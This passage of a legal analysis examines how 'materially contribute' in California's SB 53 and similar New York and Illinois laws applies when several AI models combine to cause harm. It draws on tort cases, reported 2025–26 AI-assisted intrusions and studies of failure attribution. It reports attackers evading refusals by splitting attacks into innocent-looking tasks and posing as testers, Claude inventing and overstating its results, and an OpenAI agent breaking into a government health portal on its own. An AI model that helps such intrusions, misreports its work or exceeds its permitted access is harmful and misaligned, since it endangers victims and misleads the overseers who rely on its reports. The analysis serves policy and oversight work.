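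These protections cover fewer people than the early drafts proposed. The July version covered employees generally and some contractors, but the enacted one covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that Wiener accepted such limits while bargaining with the industry, and that they exclude thousands of junior staff, freelancers and others. The article also states that employees are protected only if a problem has already hurt someone or threatens catastrophic harm. That overstates the restriction, because an employee who reports a breach of the transparency rules needs to show neither.

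Illinois adds yearly independent audits of large developers, which Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes as a first for a US state AI law. Auditors will assess whether developers comply with their obligations, and may therefore see how each developer has applied the definition before any harm occurs.

None of the three laws makes a developer pay damages for the catastrophe itself, as SB 1047 could have. Under SB 53, a large developer whose model materially contributes to 500 deaths owes no penalty for the deaths if it followed its framework, told the truth and reported on time. The victims' families would have to sue under ordinary law, which SB 53 expressly leaves in place.

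## How courts could read "materially contribute" when causes combine

No court or agency appears to have interpreted "materially contribute" in any of the three acts. SB 53 has been in force for only eleven months, and the New York and Illinois acts have not yet taken effect. Some early interpretations may also stay private, because *California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025) exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, aggregated information, starting in January 2027. If a developer reports an incident but says its model's part was immaterial, the office could accept this without the public knowing.

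A judge would therefore have to start from the statute's wording and older cases. The phrase could mean the substantial-factor test that American courts use in injury cases, any contribution more than trivial, or a contribution to whatever makes the event unlawful.

### The substantial-factor test

The Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025) instructs jurors to decide whether a reasonable person would consider the conduct more than a remote or trivial factor in the harm. An optional last sentence adds the but-for test. Judges omit that sentence when two independent causes operated at the same time and each was enough to cause the harm.

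California courts use the substantial-factor test because of the state supreme court's decision in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991). A 12-year-old boy who could not swim drowned on a lake trip with a friend's family. The trial judge defined "proximate cause" with a but-for test, and the jury found that the family was negligent but that their negligence was not a proximate cause of the death. The supreme court held that judges should stop using this instruction because it could lead jurors to look only at the cause nearest to the harm in time or space, and it approved the substantial-factor instruction instead. In an experiment the court cited, 23% of people misunderstood "proximate cause", and some of them thought it meant "approximate cause".

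This matters for AI developers because the nearest cause of an attack is usually the attacker. Under *Mitchell*, a jury should look beyond the attacker to other causes. The companion instruction, *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), tells jurors that a defendant whose negligence was a substantial factor in the harm is still responsible when someone or something else contributed as well.

In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), the Supreme Court of California said that a defendant's contribution need only be more than "negligible or theoretical". The case concerned a cancer caused by asbestos from several companies' products, and nobody could prove whose fibres had started the tumour. The court held that plaintiffs in such cases don't have to prove this, but must show, to a reasonable medical probability, that the defendant's product was a substantial factor in the total dose the person inhaled,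 and so in the risk of cancer.

The plaintiffs in *Rutherford* had wanted the court to go further and shift the burden of proof to the defendants. They relied on an older case in which two hunters carelessly fired towards the same man and a single pellet hit him in the eye. He could not show whose pellet it was, so each hunter had to prove that it was not his. The *Rutherford* court refused to extend that rule to asbestos and left the burden on the plaintiff.

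An AI-assisted attack could resemble the hunting accident if the attackers asked two models for the same code, used one answer and deleted the records. A state attorney general might want each developer to prove that its answer was not the one used. But the rule about the hunters applied because both had been negligent, and releasing a frontier model does not in itself breach any of the three acts. The state would probably still have to prove its case against each developer.

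#### When the attacker's act breaks the chain

A developer may accept that its model helped and still argue that the crime was entirely the criminal's doing. In California this is a defence, which the defendant has to prove. *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025) has four parts, and the defendant needs all of them:

- the third party acted after the defendant did
- a reasonable person would consider the third party's conduct highly unusual or extraordinary
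- the defendant did not know, and had no reason to expect, that the third party would act wrongfully
- the harm was of a different kind from what one could reasonably have expected from the defendant's conduct

A large frontier developer would struggle with the last two. If the framework it must publish discusses people using its models to make biological weapons, the developer can hardly claim it had no reason to expect an attempt.

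New York's leading case is *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting Corp.* (1980), decided by the state's Court of Appeals. A driver who had not taken his epilepsy medicine lost consciousness, and his car went through a single wooden barricade into a street excavation. It hit a worker and a kettle of boiling enamel, which splashed over him. The jury put 55% of the fault on the contractor, 35% on the driver and 10% on the utility company. The contractor argued that it was a freak accident and entirely the driver's fault.

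The court upheld the verdict. It held that a third person's act does not automatically break the causal connection, and that liability depends on whether the act was a normal or foreseeable consequence of the situation the defendant negligently created. An act doesn't excuse the defendant if the risk of that act is what made the defendant negligent, as when a car enters an excavation that lacked an adequate barrier to keep cars out.

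An intervening act can still break the causal chain. In *Derdiarian*, the court contrasted an earlier case in which a rental company supplied a car with a faulty boot lid, and another driver hit the customer when he stopped to repair it. The company was not liable for that injury because its carelessness had only put the customer in that spot. The New York Court of Appeals later applied *Derdiarian* to dismiss a claim where someone else had supplied an ill-fitting replacement wheelchair, because that event did not flow from the original negligence. A criminal getting past a filter against weapons questions seems much closer to the car in the excavation than to either of these cases.

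#### Illinois and the word "material"

Illinois courts require both cause in fact and legal cause. In *Thacker v. UNR Industries, Inc* (1992), a widow sued over asbestos her husband had breathed at work. The defendant argued that its asbestos was a small part of the total, but the Supreme Court of Illinois let the verdict for the widow stand. Product Law Perspective's *A Substantial Factor in Bringing About Change* (2019) reports that a later appellate decision, *McKinney*, required the product to be "a material element and a substantial factor" in bringing about the injury.

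In *Nolan v. Weil-McLain* (2009), the Supreme Court of Illinois ordered a new trial because the trial judge had kept the jury from hearing about a pipefitter's exposure to other companies' asbestos, which left a boiler maker as the only visible source. The court also rejected the idea that *Thacker* had created a presumption of causation. A developer in Illinois could cite *Nolan* to insist that a court hear what the other models, tools and people did.

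The best argument for reading the new statutes this way is that judges in all three states already know the test. The Illinois formula uses "material" alongside "substantial factor," and *Mitchell* quotes the same formula from an earlier California case. Courts often assume that a legislature using terms from injury law meant to adopt that law as well.

However, none of the three definitions contains the words "substantial factor". New York used them in the 2025 version of the RAISE Act, which it then repealed. Their removal is weaker evidence than it looks, because New York adopted California's definition almost whole and may not have considered this phrase. The substantial-factor test would also bring its exceptions with it, so a developer could use the but-for sentence or the rules on intervening acts to argue that it had nothing to report.

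### Anything more than trivial

The closest match to the statutory wording is in *Bonnington Castings Ltd v Wardlaw* (1956), a House of Lords decision on appeal from Scotland. A worker at a foundry in Leith had developed a lung disease after breathing silica dust for eight years. Some of the dust came from pneumatic hammers, and at that time nobody knew how to prevent it. The rest came from grinders whose extraction system the employer had allowed to clog, in breach of safety regulations.

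The worker had to prove that the breach had "caused or materially contributed to" his disease. The House of Lords held that he had, although the hammers' dust had also contributed. Lord Reid reasoned that every contribution is material unless it is so small that the law disregards it, because he saw no category between the two.

A court that followed Lord Reid would count any contribution that was more than trivial. The text supports this reading, because "materially contribute" already has this meaning in British and Australian law. The reading also suits statutes that are mainly about giving information to the state. A missing report could leave the authorities unaware of a serious danger, which is worse than a developer losing some time and being embarrassed by an unnecessary report.

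But *Bonnington* does not bind any American court, and there is no sign that California's drafters had it in mind. Lawyers who use it disagree about what it decided. The British law firm Mills & Reeve presents material contribution as a test for cases in which complex medical evidence makes but-for causation impossible to prove. In *'Material contribution' should be seen as an example of the 'but for' test*, Foster (2023) argues that the case was never an exception to but-for causation, because both sources of dust together caused the disease and the unlawful dust was a necessary part of that total.

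Foster also quotes an Australian judge, James Edelman, who takes the broader view that in exceptional cases a person can be responsible for materially contributing to a loss that would have happened anyway. Edelman traces the idea to a Scottish case about several factories that polluted a river, where no single factory's waste had to be necessary for the nuisance. A court looking abroad for guidance would have to choose between these accounts.

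A "more than trivial" standard might also cover too much. A criminal group that uses AI for all its paperwork will have some help from a model at every stage, even for a task as minor as booking a van. The rest of the definition limits this because the incident must still involve a frontier model doing one of the listed things.

This reading differs less from the substantial-factor test than one might expect from the names. California's threshold, "more than negligible or theoretical", is about as low as Lord Reid's. In practice, the two differ in the but-for sentence and in the defence that someone else's act broke the chain of causation.

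### A contribution to what is unlawful

The remaining reading comes from internet law. Section 230 protects websites from liability for their users' posts, but not for content that a site itself helped to develop. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, considered a roommate-matching site. The site required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to decide which listings to show them. Housing groups said that this broke anti-discrimination laws.

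The court held that a site helps to develop unlawful content if it contributes materially to the alleged illegality. Section 230 therefore did not protect the compulsory questions or the matching based on them, but it did protect an open comment box, because the site had not asked for anything discriminatory there. An ordinary search engine would not lose its protection merely because someone used it to look for something illegal.

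Applied to SB 53, this would require a model to contribute to the criminal or dangerous part of an incident. If a gang uses one model to write an attack program and another to keep its accounts, only the first would count, even if the gang could not have survived without the bookkeeping. That result is attractive. The phrase is also familiar to California technology lawyers, some of whom presumably worked on the bill.

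*Roommates.com* is hard to apply here because it required a contribution to illegality, while the three acts require a contribution to deaths, injuries or property loss. One of the listed kinds of incident, a model evading its developer's or user's control, need not involve any crime, so there may be no illegality to contribute to. The search-engine comparison also helps little, because a frontier model is a general tool like a search engine but can also give the user the expert help that the definition lists.

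This seems the weakest of the three readings. A court that wanted the same result could reach it on narrower grounds, by treating help with background tasks as immaterial.

### Two models that each gave enough help

Suppose two members of a group make a nerve agent in separate garages. One relies on expert-level help from company A's model, the other on equally good help from company B's. They release both batches in the same station at the same moment. Either batch alone would have killed the same 60 people, so neither model is a but-for cause of the deaths.

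Both models count under the substantial-factor test. California judges leave out the but-for sentence in this situation, and *Mitchell* repeats the rule that a negligent person can't escape responsibility because the same harm would have happened anyway. Both models also count under the *Roommates.com* reading, since each helped to make the weapon. The result under the *Bonnington* reading is less certain. Edelman's account would probably include both models, but on Foster's account *Bonnington* does not address the problem, because the foundry had no second set of causes that would have been enough to cause the harm by itself.

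Suppose three batches come from three different models, and any two would have killed everyone. No single batch is necessary or sufficient. The Judicial Council of California cites a 2017 tobacco case, *Major v. R.J. Reynolds*, which also treated such partial combinations as multiple sufficient causes. All three models should therefore count as materially contributing.

The hardest version has only one batch. The group follows instructions from A's model. B's model is on sale and would have given the same help, but nobody in the group uses it, so B contributes nothing. A could argue that the same people would have died without its model because the group would have gone to B. The exception to the but-for sentence covers causes operating at the same time, and B's model was not operating. The standard instruction therefore gives A a better argument when the group used only A's model than when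 the group also used a rival's, which is hard to defend.

The state could reply that A needs evidence that the group would have turned to B and succeeded. The harm might also have differed in its details, with other victims on another day, and *Mitchell* notes that the substantial-factor test helps where a similar but not identical harm would have followed anyway. A court would probably find that A's model materially contributed.

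| What happened | Substantial factor | More than trivial | Contribution to what is unlawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group used both models, and each gave enough help | Both count | Both probably count | Both count |
| The group used A's model, and B's was available but unused | A probably counts, B does not | A probably counts, B does not | A counts, B does not |
| A's model explained how to make the weapon, and B's planned the group's journey to the station | A counts, B is arguable | A counts, B is arguable | Only A counts |

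### Whether "a frontier model" can mean several

All three states have a general rule that words in the singular can include the plural, so "a frontier model" in the definition could mean several models. California's Business and Professions Code, which contains SB 53, and New York's General Construction Law state the rule firmly, while the Illinois Statute on Statutes provides only that singular words "may" apply to several things. In each state, a court can set the rule aside if the context indicates otherwise.

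Reading "a frontier model" to include several models could matter when attackers split up the work. Suppose one model helps with the chemistry of a weapon, a second with the spraying equipment and a third with storage, and none alone provides expert-level assistance. On the plural reading, the three together may have provided it. Otherwise, attackers could keep an incident outside the definition by spreading their questions across models, which a legislature is unlikely to want. But each developer sees only the conversations with its own model, so it may have no way of knowing that the incident qualifies.

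Adding up different companies' contributions as well would go too far. In theory, the same rule lets a court read "a frontier developer's" conduct as several developers' conduct. A company whose model contributed almost nothing would then have to report an incident because of what its competitors' models contributed. The duties fall on each developer separately, which is a good reason to require that each one's own conduct contribute materially.

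A developer's lawyers would argue that "a" may mean only one model, because the drafters wrote "one or more" elsewhere when they meant several. The reporting duty covers incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same words. The argument has some force, but drafters often add such words out of caution, even though the general rule makes them unnecessary.

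#### The same model or a different one

The drafters' use of "a" and "the" supports the literal reading of the definition, under which one company's model can contribute to an attack that another company's model carries out. Elsewhere, they wrote "the" when they meant a model already mentioned. The exclusion for combined software first mentions "a frontier model" and then refers to whether "the frontier model" materially contributed, and the definition of "deploy" follows the same pattern. But in the main definition, they wrote "a frontier model" both for the developer's conduct and for the incident.

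Other parts of the acts assume a single model. Developers must not make false statements about catastrophic risk "from" their own frontier models, and their frameworks must describe how they assess whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". These phrases fit a company examining its own product's capabilities, but they fit less well if the company must also predict what a competitor's agent will do with the product's output.

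Suppose A's model writes a program for testing door locks, and B's agent later uses it to open a prison's cells and cause a riot. If the two mentions of a model must refer to the same one, the incident can count against B but not A. If they can refer to different models, A may also have a duty to report, but only if its contribution was material and the risk was foreseeable. The second reading fits the grammar better, and those two conditions would keep it from becoming absurd. A court might still prefer the first because developers could apply it much more easily before release.

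### Why injury cases are an imperfect guide

The same facts can look quite different to a court assessing a past injury than to one assessing a catastrophic risk, which is mostly a forecast.

Suppose a developer estimates that the chance of a certain attack next year is 2% without its model and 3% with it. If the attack happens and nobody learns more about it, there is a one in three chance that it would not have happened without the model, assuming the model prevents no attacks. California plaintiffs generally have to show that causation is more likely than not, so a plaintiff relying on a but-for test would lose. That would not mean the developer was entitled to ignore the risk beforehand, since a careful company would take a 50% increase in risk seriously.

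*Rutherford* is the closest of these cases to the statutes because it lets a plaintiff prove a contribution to risk. But the court adopted that approach for people who already had cancer and whose exposure could be established with evidence. A developer assessing an unreleased model has no victim or exposure to examine.

The comparison also differs, because "conduct" in the California instructions means the defendant's careless or otherwise wrongful act. If a developer installed a weak filter and the attackers would have beaten a strong one too, the developer's carelessness made no difference. Under SB 53, the relevant conduct is developing, storing, using or deploying the model, none of which has to be wrongful. The court would ask what the release contributed, even if no one could have built a better filter.

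Finally, a low threshold works in injury law because once several defendants count as causes, the jury can divide the fault between them, as it did in *Derdiarian*. The three acts have no such second stage, so a company whose model accounted for a tenth of the harm has to file the same report as one whose model accounted for nine tenths. But filing a report is a much lighter burden than paying damages, so a low threshold is easier to accept here than it would be if the acts made developers compensate victims.

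The older cases fit critical safety incidents better, because these usually involve harm that has already occurred. But a jury hears experts and sees years of documents, while a developer in New York will have 72 hours to report and will often have to do so based on a suspicion that no court would accept as proof.

### A second company as the maker of a component

One recent case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, came close to testing how injury law treats a company whose technology is used in another company's AI product. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a chatbot app, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She also sued Google, where the app's founders had worked on language models.

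Google argued that it had not made the app. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed the claim against Google as a component maker to proceed. A component maker can be liable if the component itself is defective, or if the maker was substantially involved in integrating it into the finished product and the integration made the product defective. Conway held that Garcia had alleged enough about Google's role in integrating its models into the app.

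At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway did not decide whether any Google model had contributed to the death. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, and the case ended without a verdict on causation.

The ruling helps with a narrow group of cases, in which two companies worked together on a product. It would be less useful against a developer that only sells access to its model, since supplying a sound component does not usually make a company liable for what a customer builds with it. It would help least where a criminal combines the models of companies that have never dealt with each other, because only the criminal integrated them.

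## Incidents of 2025 and 2026, and how well harm can be traced to one model

However courts interpret "materially contribute", companies already face the question of what their model did in an attack and how much it mattered. Three incidents from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how hard this is to answer. Nobody has reported a death or a property loss near $1 billion in any of them, so all three fell below the thresholds for catastrophic risk.

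### Espionage with one company's model

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group it believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude Code, its AI agent for programming, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's own account, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), states that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and that the company confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

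The attackers built a program that broke each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the attackers claimed to work for security firms testing defences. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to breaking into it. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. Most of the other software was ordinary open-source security tools.

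Anthropic could see what Claude did, but it acknowledges that it cannot see what other companies' models do. If the group had also used a rival's model to pick targets or translate stolen files, Anthropic's records would not show it. There is also evidence that the attackers later passed their access to other teams. If one of those teams had shut down a chemical plant six months later, Claude would have contributed to the disaster, but Anthropic might never have learned of the connection.

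Even the records that Anthropic does have need checking. Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. An investigator who relied on Claude's own summaries would have credited it with more than it achieved.

SB 53 was not yet in force, and the harm would have been too small to meet its definition anyway. It is also debatable whether the attacks lacked meaningful human supervision, as the definition requires. Anthropic's report supports both sides, because it describes an attack "largely executed without human intervention at scale" but also has a heading that refers to "human supervision". Ten minutes is not long to review four hours of work, but a person decided whether each break-in would go ahead and which data to take, so it would be difficult to call the supervision meaningless.

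### Two companies' models in Mexico

In the second case, a hacker attacked Mexican government agencies. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reported the findings of the Israeli company Gambit Security on 25 February 2026. At that point, the activity seemed to have started in December and lasted about a month. The security company Check Point later said it ran from late December to mid-February and affected nine agencies.

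The hacker used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and Claude Code carried out about 75% of the remote commands sent to government computers, according to SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies*. One target was a water and drainage utility in Monterrey, which SecurityWeek says the hacker attacked in January. Dragos, an industrial security company, helped Gambit with this part of the investigation, and its report *AI in the Breach* describes Claude as the main technical executor. After compromising the utility's office network, the hacker tried to get into its operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment.

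OpenAI's role is harder to establish. Engadget's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to attack multiple government agencies in Mexico* relays reports that the hacker asked ChatGPT how to move through networks, which credentials were needed and how to avoid detection. OpenAI told reporters that it had identified attempts to break its rules and that its tools had refused to comply. But Dragos reports substantial evidence that the hacker used both companies' models for core parts of the intrusion.

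Both accounts could be true, because a model might refuse only the requests that look criminal. A refusal is also much easier to find in a company's logs than a harmless-looking answer that later proves useful. The breach itself is also disputed. SC Media reports that Gambit counted nearly 195 million stolen taxpayer records, while Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breach.

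Most of what outsiders know comes from the attacker's own materials. Check Point notes that researchers discovered what had happened only after recovering material from servers the attacker controlled. Those servers held traces of both companies' models, a combination that neither company's logs would have shown. Some attackers will not leave such a complete record where others can find it.

If the harm had been large enough, Claude's 75% share of the commands would be good evidence of a material contribution, but it wouldn't measure how much Claude contributed. One answer about where to find an administrator's password could matter more than a thousand routine commands, and a model that gave only that answer would account for none of the commands.

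The case would probably also have fallen outside the definition because a person was directing the attack. The hacker wrote prompts, kept going when Claude objected, and consulted a second model. That looks like meaningful supervision, or at least much more supervision than in the espionage campaign. OpenAI also has not published how much computing power it used to train GPT-4.1, so it is unclear whether GPT-4.1 is a frontier model.

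The value of the data could also have been disputed. If each of 195 million records were worth $5.13, the total would pass $1 billion. But the tax authority still has its records, so a developer could argue that the theft of a copy is not a "loss of" property, and SB 53 does not settle that question.

It does not seem unusual for attackers to use several companies' models. Unit 42, a threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, connects the Mexican case with activity that continued until June 2026, and cites reports that the attackers used several models to solve problems as they arose. VentureBeat mentions a separate campaign in which Russian-speaking hackers used commercial AI tools to break into more than 600 firewalls in 55 countries within five weeks.

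### One company's agent in Australia

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. Officials said it was working on a health research task at the time, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). So apparently no one had given the agent a criminal goal.

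Of the three incidents, this is the easiest to attribute. The published accounts name one AI company, and no human attacker used the model to carry out the intrusion. If nobody approved the break-in, it is also the clearest example of a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is conduct that SB 53 lists. But Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor, and the incident fell far below the thresholds.

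OpenAI probably did not have to report the break-in in California either. A break-in alone is not a critical safety incident under SB 53, and the accounts of this one describe no injury and no model deceiving its own developer.

Disclosure was slow even though attribution was easy. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, reports that officials were furious that OpenAI took months to tell them. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, adds that three other government systems may have been compromised. Australia may have caused some of the delay itself, since emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reveal delays and worries in Canberra.

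| Incident | AI models | Where the evidence was | A listed cyberattack? | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Claude | Anthropic's logs, for Claude's part only | Arguable, because people approved the main steps | Stolen data |
| Mexican agencies, 2025–26 | Claude and GPT-4.1 | The hacker's servers, and partly each company's logs | Probably not, because a person directed it | Stolen data, in dispute |
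| Medicare portal, 2026 | An OpenAI agent | Presumably OpenAI's and the portal's logs | Probably, if nobody approved it | Access to non-public files |

### Finding the agent that caused a failure

When a team of agents fails a task, the people who built it face the related problem of finding out which agent was responsible and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) was the first study of whether language models could work this out from the logs.

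Researchers collected 184 failures from 127 systems of agents that had tried to answer practical questions, often by searching the web or reading files. Three experts labelled the agent and the step at fault in each failure, which took about 84 hours in total. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those cases by discussion. When language models were used to label the same failures, the best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

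Zhang and colleagues call a mistake "decisive" if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, provided that the agents then handled the later steps correctly. If several mistakes meet this test, they blame the earliest. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a team of agents had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. Code correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer. The misreading is decisive because the answer would otherwise have been right.

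Results improved a good deal in 2026. BLADE first estimates which earlier steps each decision relied on, then checks whether the agent used the information from those steps faithfully. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) works backwards from the final result and gives the model a shortened log of the steps connected to it. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 new failures with much fuller logs, including the instructions each agent received, and also tried rerunning the system from a suspicious step.

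| Study | Failures examined | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Luo and colleagues, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | The same 184 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Luo and colleagues, long logs | 1,140, averaging 156 steps | 52.3% | 23.6% |
| Chen and colleagues, full logs | 220 | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, with reruns | The same 220 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
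| Guo and colleagues | 1,228 | 66.8% | 57.6% |

These figures are not directly comparable because the failures differ and some methods had more help. Luo and colleagues supplied the correct answer to each task for the 184 failures but not for the long logs, and Guo and colleagues never supplied it. Newer models alone do not solve the problem. In *CatchBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 found the decisive step in 45% of failures, and the later GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45% and 50% in repeated runs.

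BLADE's average also hides a large gap between test cases in which researchers planted a mistake, which are common, and those in which the agents failed on their own. For the multi-agent system Magentic-One, BLADE found the right step in 80.9% of the runs with planted mistakes but in only 31.0% of the others. Real incidents are much more like the second group.

At best, the methods identify the wrong agent in about three out of ten failures. That accuracy is useful to a programmer, who can check the suggested step and move on if it seems fine, but it would be weak evidence in a dispute about which of two companies' models contributed to a disaster.

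#### When the definition of blame decides the answer

Some of the errors may only reflect different definitions of blame. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and a second agent whose job is to check facts lets it through. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the first agent is to blame, because its mistake came first and correcting it would have saved the task. Chen and colleagues would blame the second, because the team could still have recovered until that agent missed the invented fact.

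If the inventor runs on company A's model and the checker on company B's, a different company is at fault under each definition. The statutes don't require choosing between them, since both models can materially contribute to one harm. A method that always identifies a single model as the cause is therefore narrower than the legal test, and could lead a company to conclude wrongly that its model was not responsible because another model's mistake came first.

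Experts also disagree about which agent or step caused a failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) records several people's views of each failure without requiring agreement, on the grounds that they may reasonably differ about which steps caused it. In Chen and colleagues' study, experts disagreed before discussion, more often about the step than about the agent.

All these studies look for the mistake that made a task fail, but an attack causes harm when the task succeeds. If one model finds a weakness in a hospital's network and another writes a program to exploit it, neither has made a mistake in these studies' sense. Researchers could adapt the method to look for a step whose failure would have stopped the attack, but a long attack might have dozens of such steps.

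#### Missing logs and reruns

The tests also make attribution easier because the researchers have a log from every agent. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' instructions and the description of the system, leaving mainly what each agent had produced, accuracy fell from 66% to 54% for identifying the agent and from 30% to 17% for identifying the step. They also estimate that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in Zhang and colleagues' data from such records.

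A developer investigating an attack that used several companies' models would usually have even less to work with. It would have both sides of the conversation with its own model but nothing from the others. None of these published tests removes a whole company's agents from the log, but doing so would presumably have a worse effect than removing the instructions.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that even a complete log shows only the order of events, not whether one caused another. To test for causation, someone has to restore the system to the moment in question, change one thing and let it run again, which is the but-for test carried out as an experiment.

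Such reruns are easy to get wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a test environment at 24 points and restored identical copies, with a fixed program in place of an AI model. The environment included tools that sometimes failed at random. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved copies had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. The task's overall result was the same either way, so the differences were not serious in this test, but an investigator who only compared the copies with one another would have missed them.

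An exact rerun may not be possible with models that run on a company's servers, because the same request can produce different answers. An investigator could instead run the attack many times with and without the model and compare how often it succeeds. For a cyberattack on a bank, this would require a realistic copy of the bank's network as it was on the day of the attack, and an assumption about what the attackers would have done without the model.

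### Dividing a combined effect among several models

Experiments with people have a similar limit. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who could use several language models with novices who had only the internet. Both groups worked on eight sets of biosecurity-relevant biology tasks, on a computer rather than in a laboratory. The novices with models were about 4.2 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9).

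That is a large effect, and it is evidence of what AI as a whole adds. It doesn't show how much any one model added, because the comparison was between having the models and not having them. Counting how often people opened each model would not help much, because they may have turned to model B only after model A had failed. B would then have received the harder questions and would look worse than it is.

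To separate the models, the researchers would need more groups. With two models they would need four: neither model, only A, only B, and both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the groups solve these shares of the tasks:

| Models available | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Only A | 30% |
| Only B | 30% |
| Both | 35% |

Together the models add 25 percentage points. Model A adds 20 points for people who have nothing else, but only 5 for people who already have B. Likewise, B adds 20 points on its own and 5 for people who already have A. If each developer reports the smaller number, the contributions total 10 points, which leaves 15 of the 25 unattributed. If each reports the larger number, they total 40, which is more than the two models add together.

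Splitting the 25 points equally would assign 12.5 to each model. This convention may be fair, but the experiment did not measure each model's share. The number of groups also doubles with each extra model, so a trial of five models would need 32 groups, or 1,600 participants at 50 per group.

The choice of comparison matters most before release, when a developer must assess whether its model could materially contribute to a catastrophe. If the developer of A compares its model with the internet alone, it would find a gain of 20 points. If it also lets everyone in the test use B, it would find a gain of 5 and might call the contribution immaterial. SB 53 does not prescribe either test, but its exclusion for public information does not count information from other foundation models. This suggests that a developer should not include a rival's model in the baseline.

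### What a developer can know before the deadline

Anthropic needed ten days to map the espionage campaign, which involved one company's model and left detailed records. Ten days is within California's 15-day reporting limit. If the harm had been large enough to require a report, a developer would probably have had to file it in the middle of the investigation under the 72-hour limit in New York and Illinois.

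The deadlines are less strict than they look, because they do not necessarily start on the date of the attack. Suppose that on 1 March a model carries out a cyberattack that meets every part of the definition except possibly the amount of loss. On 20 March the police tell the developer that the attackers used its model, and estimates of the loss range from $700 million to $1.3 billion. On 2 May accountants conclude that the loss was $1.2 billion.

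In New York and Illinois, the developer could probably form a reasonable belief on 20 March and would have to report by 23 March. In California, the state could argue that the developer also discovered the incident on 20 March, so the report was due on 4 April. The developer might answer that it discovered only an attack in March, and could not have discovered a critical safety incident until it knew the loss was over $1 billion, which would give it until 17 May.

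When several developers are involved, each could have a different deadline for the same event. In the invented attack on the payment firms, the developer of model A has the group's planning conversations, and the developer of model B has its requests for software. The developer of model C has no records of the group's use, because the group ran a downloaded copy on its own machines. None of the developers can tell from its own records how much money the firms lost. Model B's developer may not even be able to tell that the software was connected to the attack, especially if the requests looked as ordinary as the jobs that the espionage group gave Claude.

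SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to make a model's actions traceable, but SB 53 has no equivalent. It also does not require them to keep customers' conversations in case of a later investigation. Companies have good reasons to delete these conversations, including privacy, but a developer that deletes them early may never discover an incident it would have had to report.

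Under SB 53, the state's reporting form has to ask for four things:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short, plain description of it
- whether it involved the developer's internal use of a frontier model

The act does not require a question about other companies' models or about how certain the developer is of its own model's role. A developer could include both in the description, and probably should if its evidence is incomplete. Its lawyers may worry about the question of why the incident qualifies, because if the victims' families ever obtained the report, they could use a statement that the model materially contributed to 60 deaths against the company. The exemption from public records law makes it less likely that they would obtain it. Because developers can amend a report, they can more easily file early and include their doubts.

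The public does not know how companies have handled this so far. Even the anonymised figures due from the Office of Emergency Services may not show much about joint harm, because a total of two reports could mean two attacks or one attack that two developers reported separately.

The office could notice that two reports have the same date and describe the same victim, which neither developer could do alone. The reporting system must also accept reports from members of the public, so a security company that recovers an attacker's server, as Gambit did, could send the state information that none of the developers has.

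## Harm by several models, tools and agents under each definition

Suppose investigators recover every record of the hypothetical attack on the payment firms: the planning conversations with model A, the requests to model B for software, and model C's logs from the day of the attack. They find that A and B both helped a great deal and that the firms lost $1.2 billion. On a literal reading of SB 53, neither A's developer nor B's would have to report the attack, because model C, a smaller model, carried it out.

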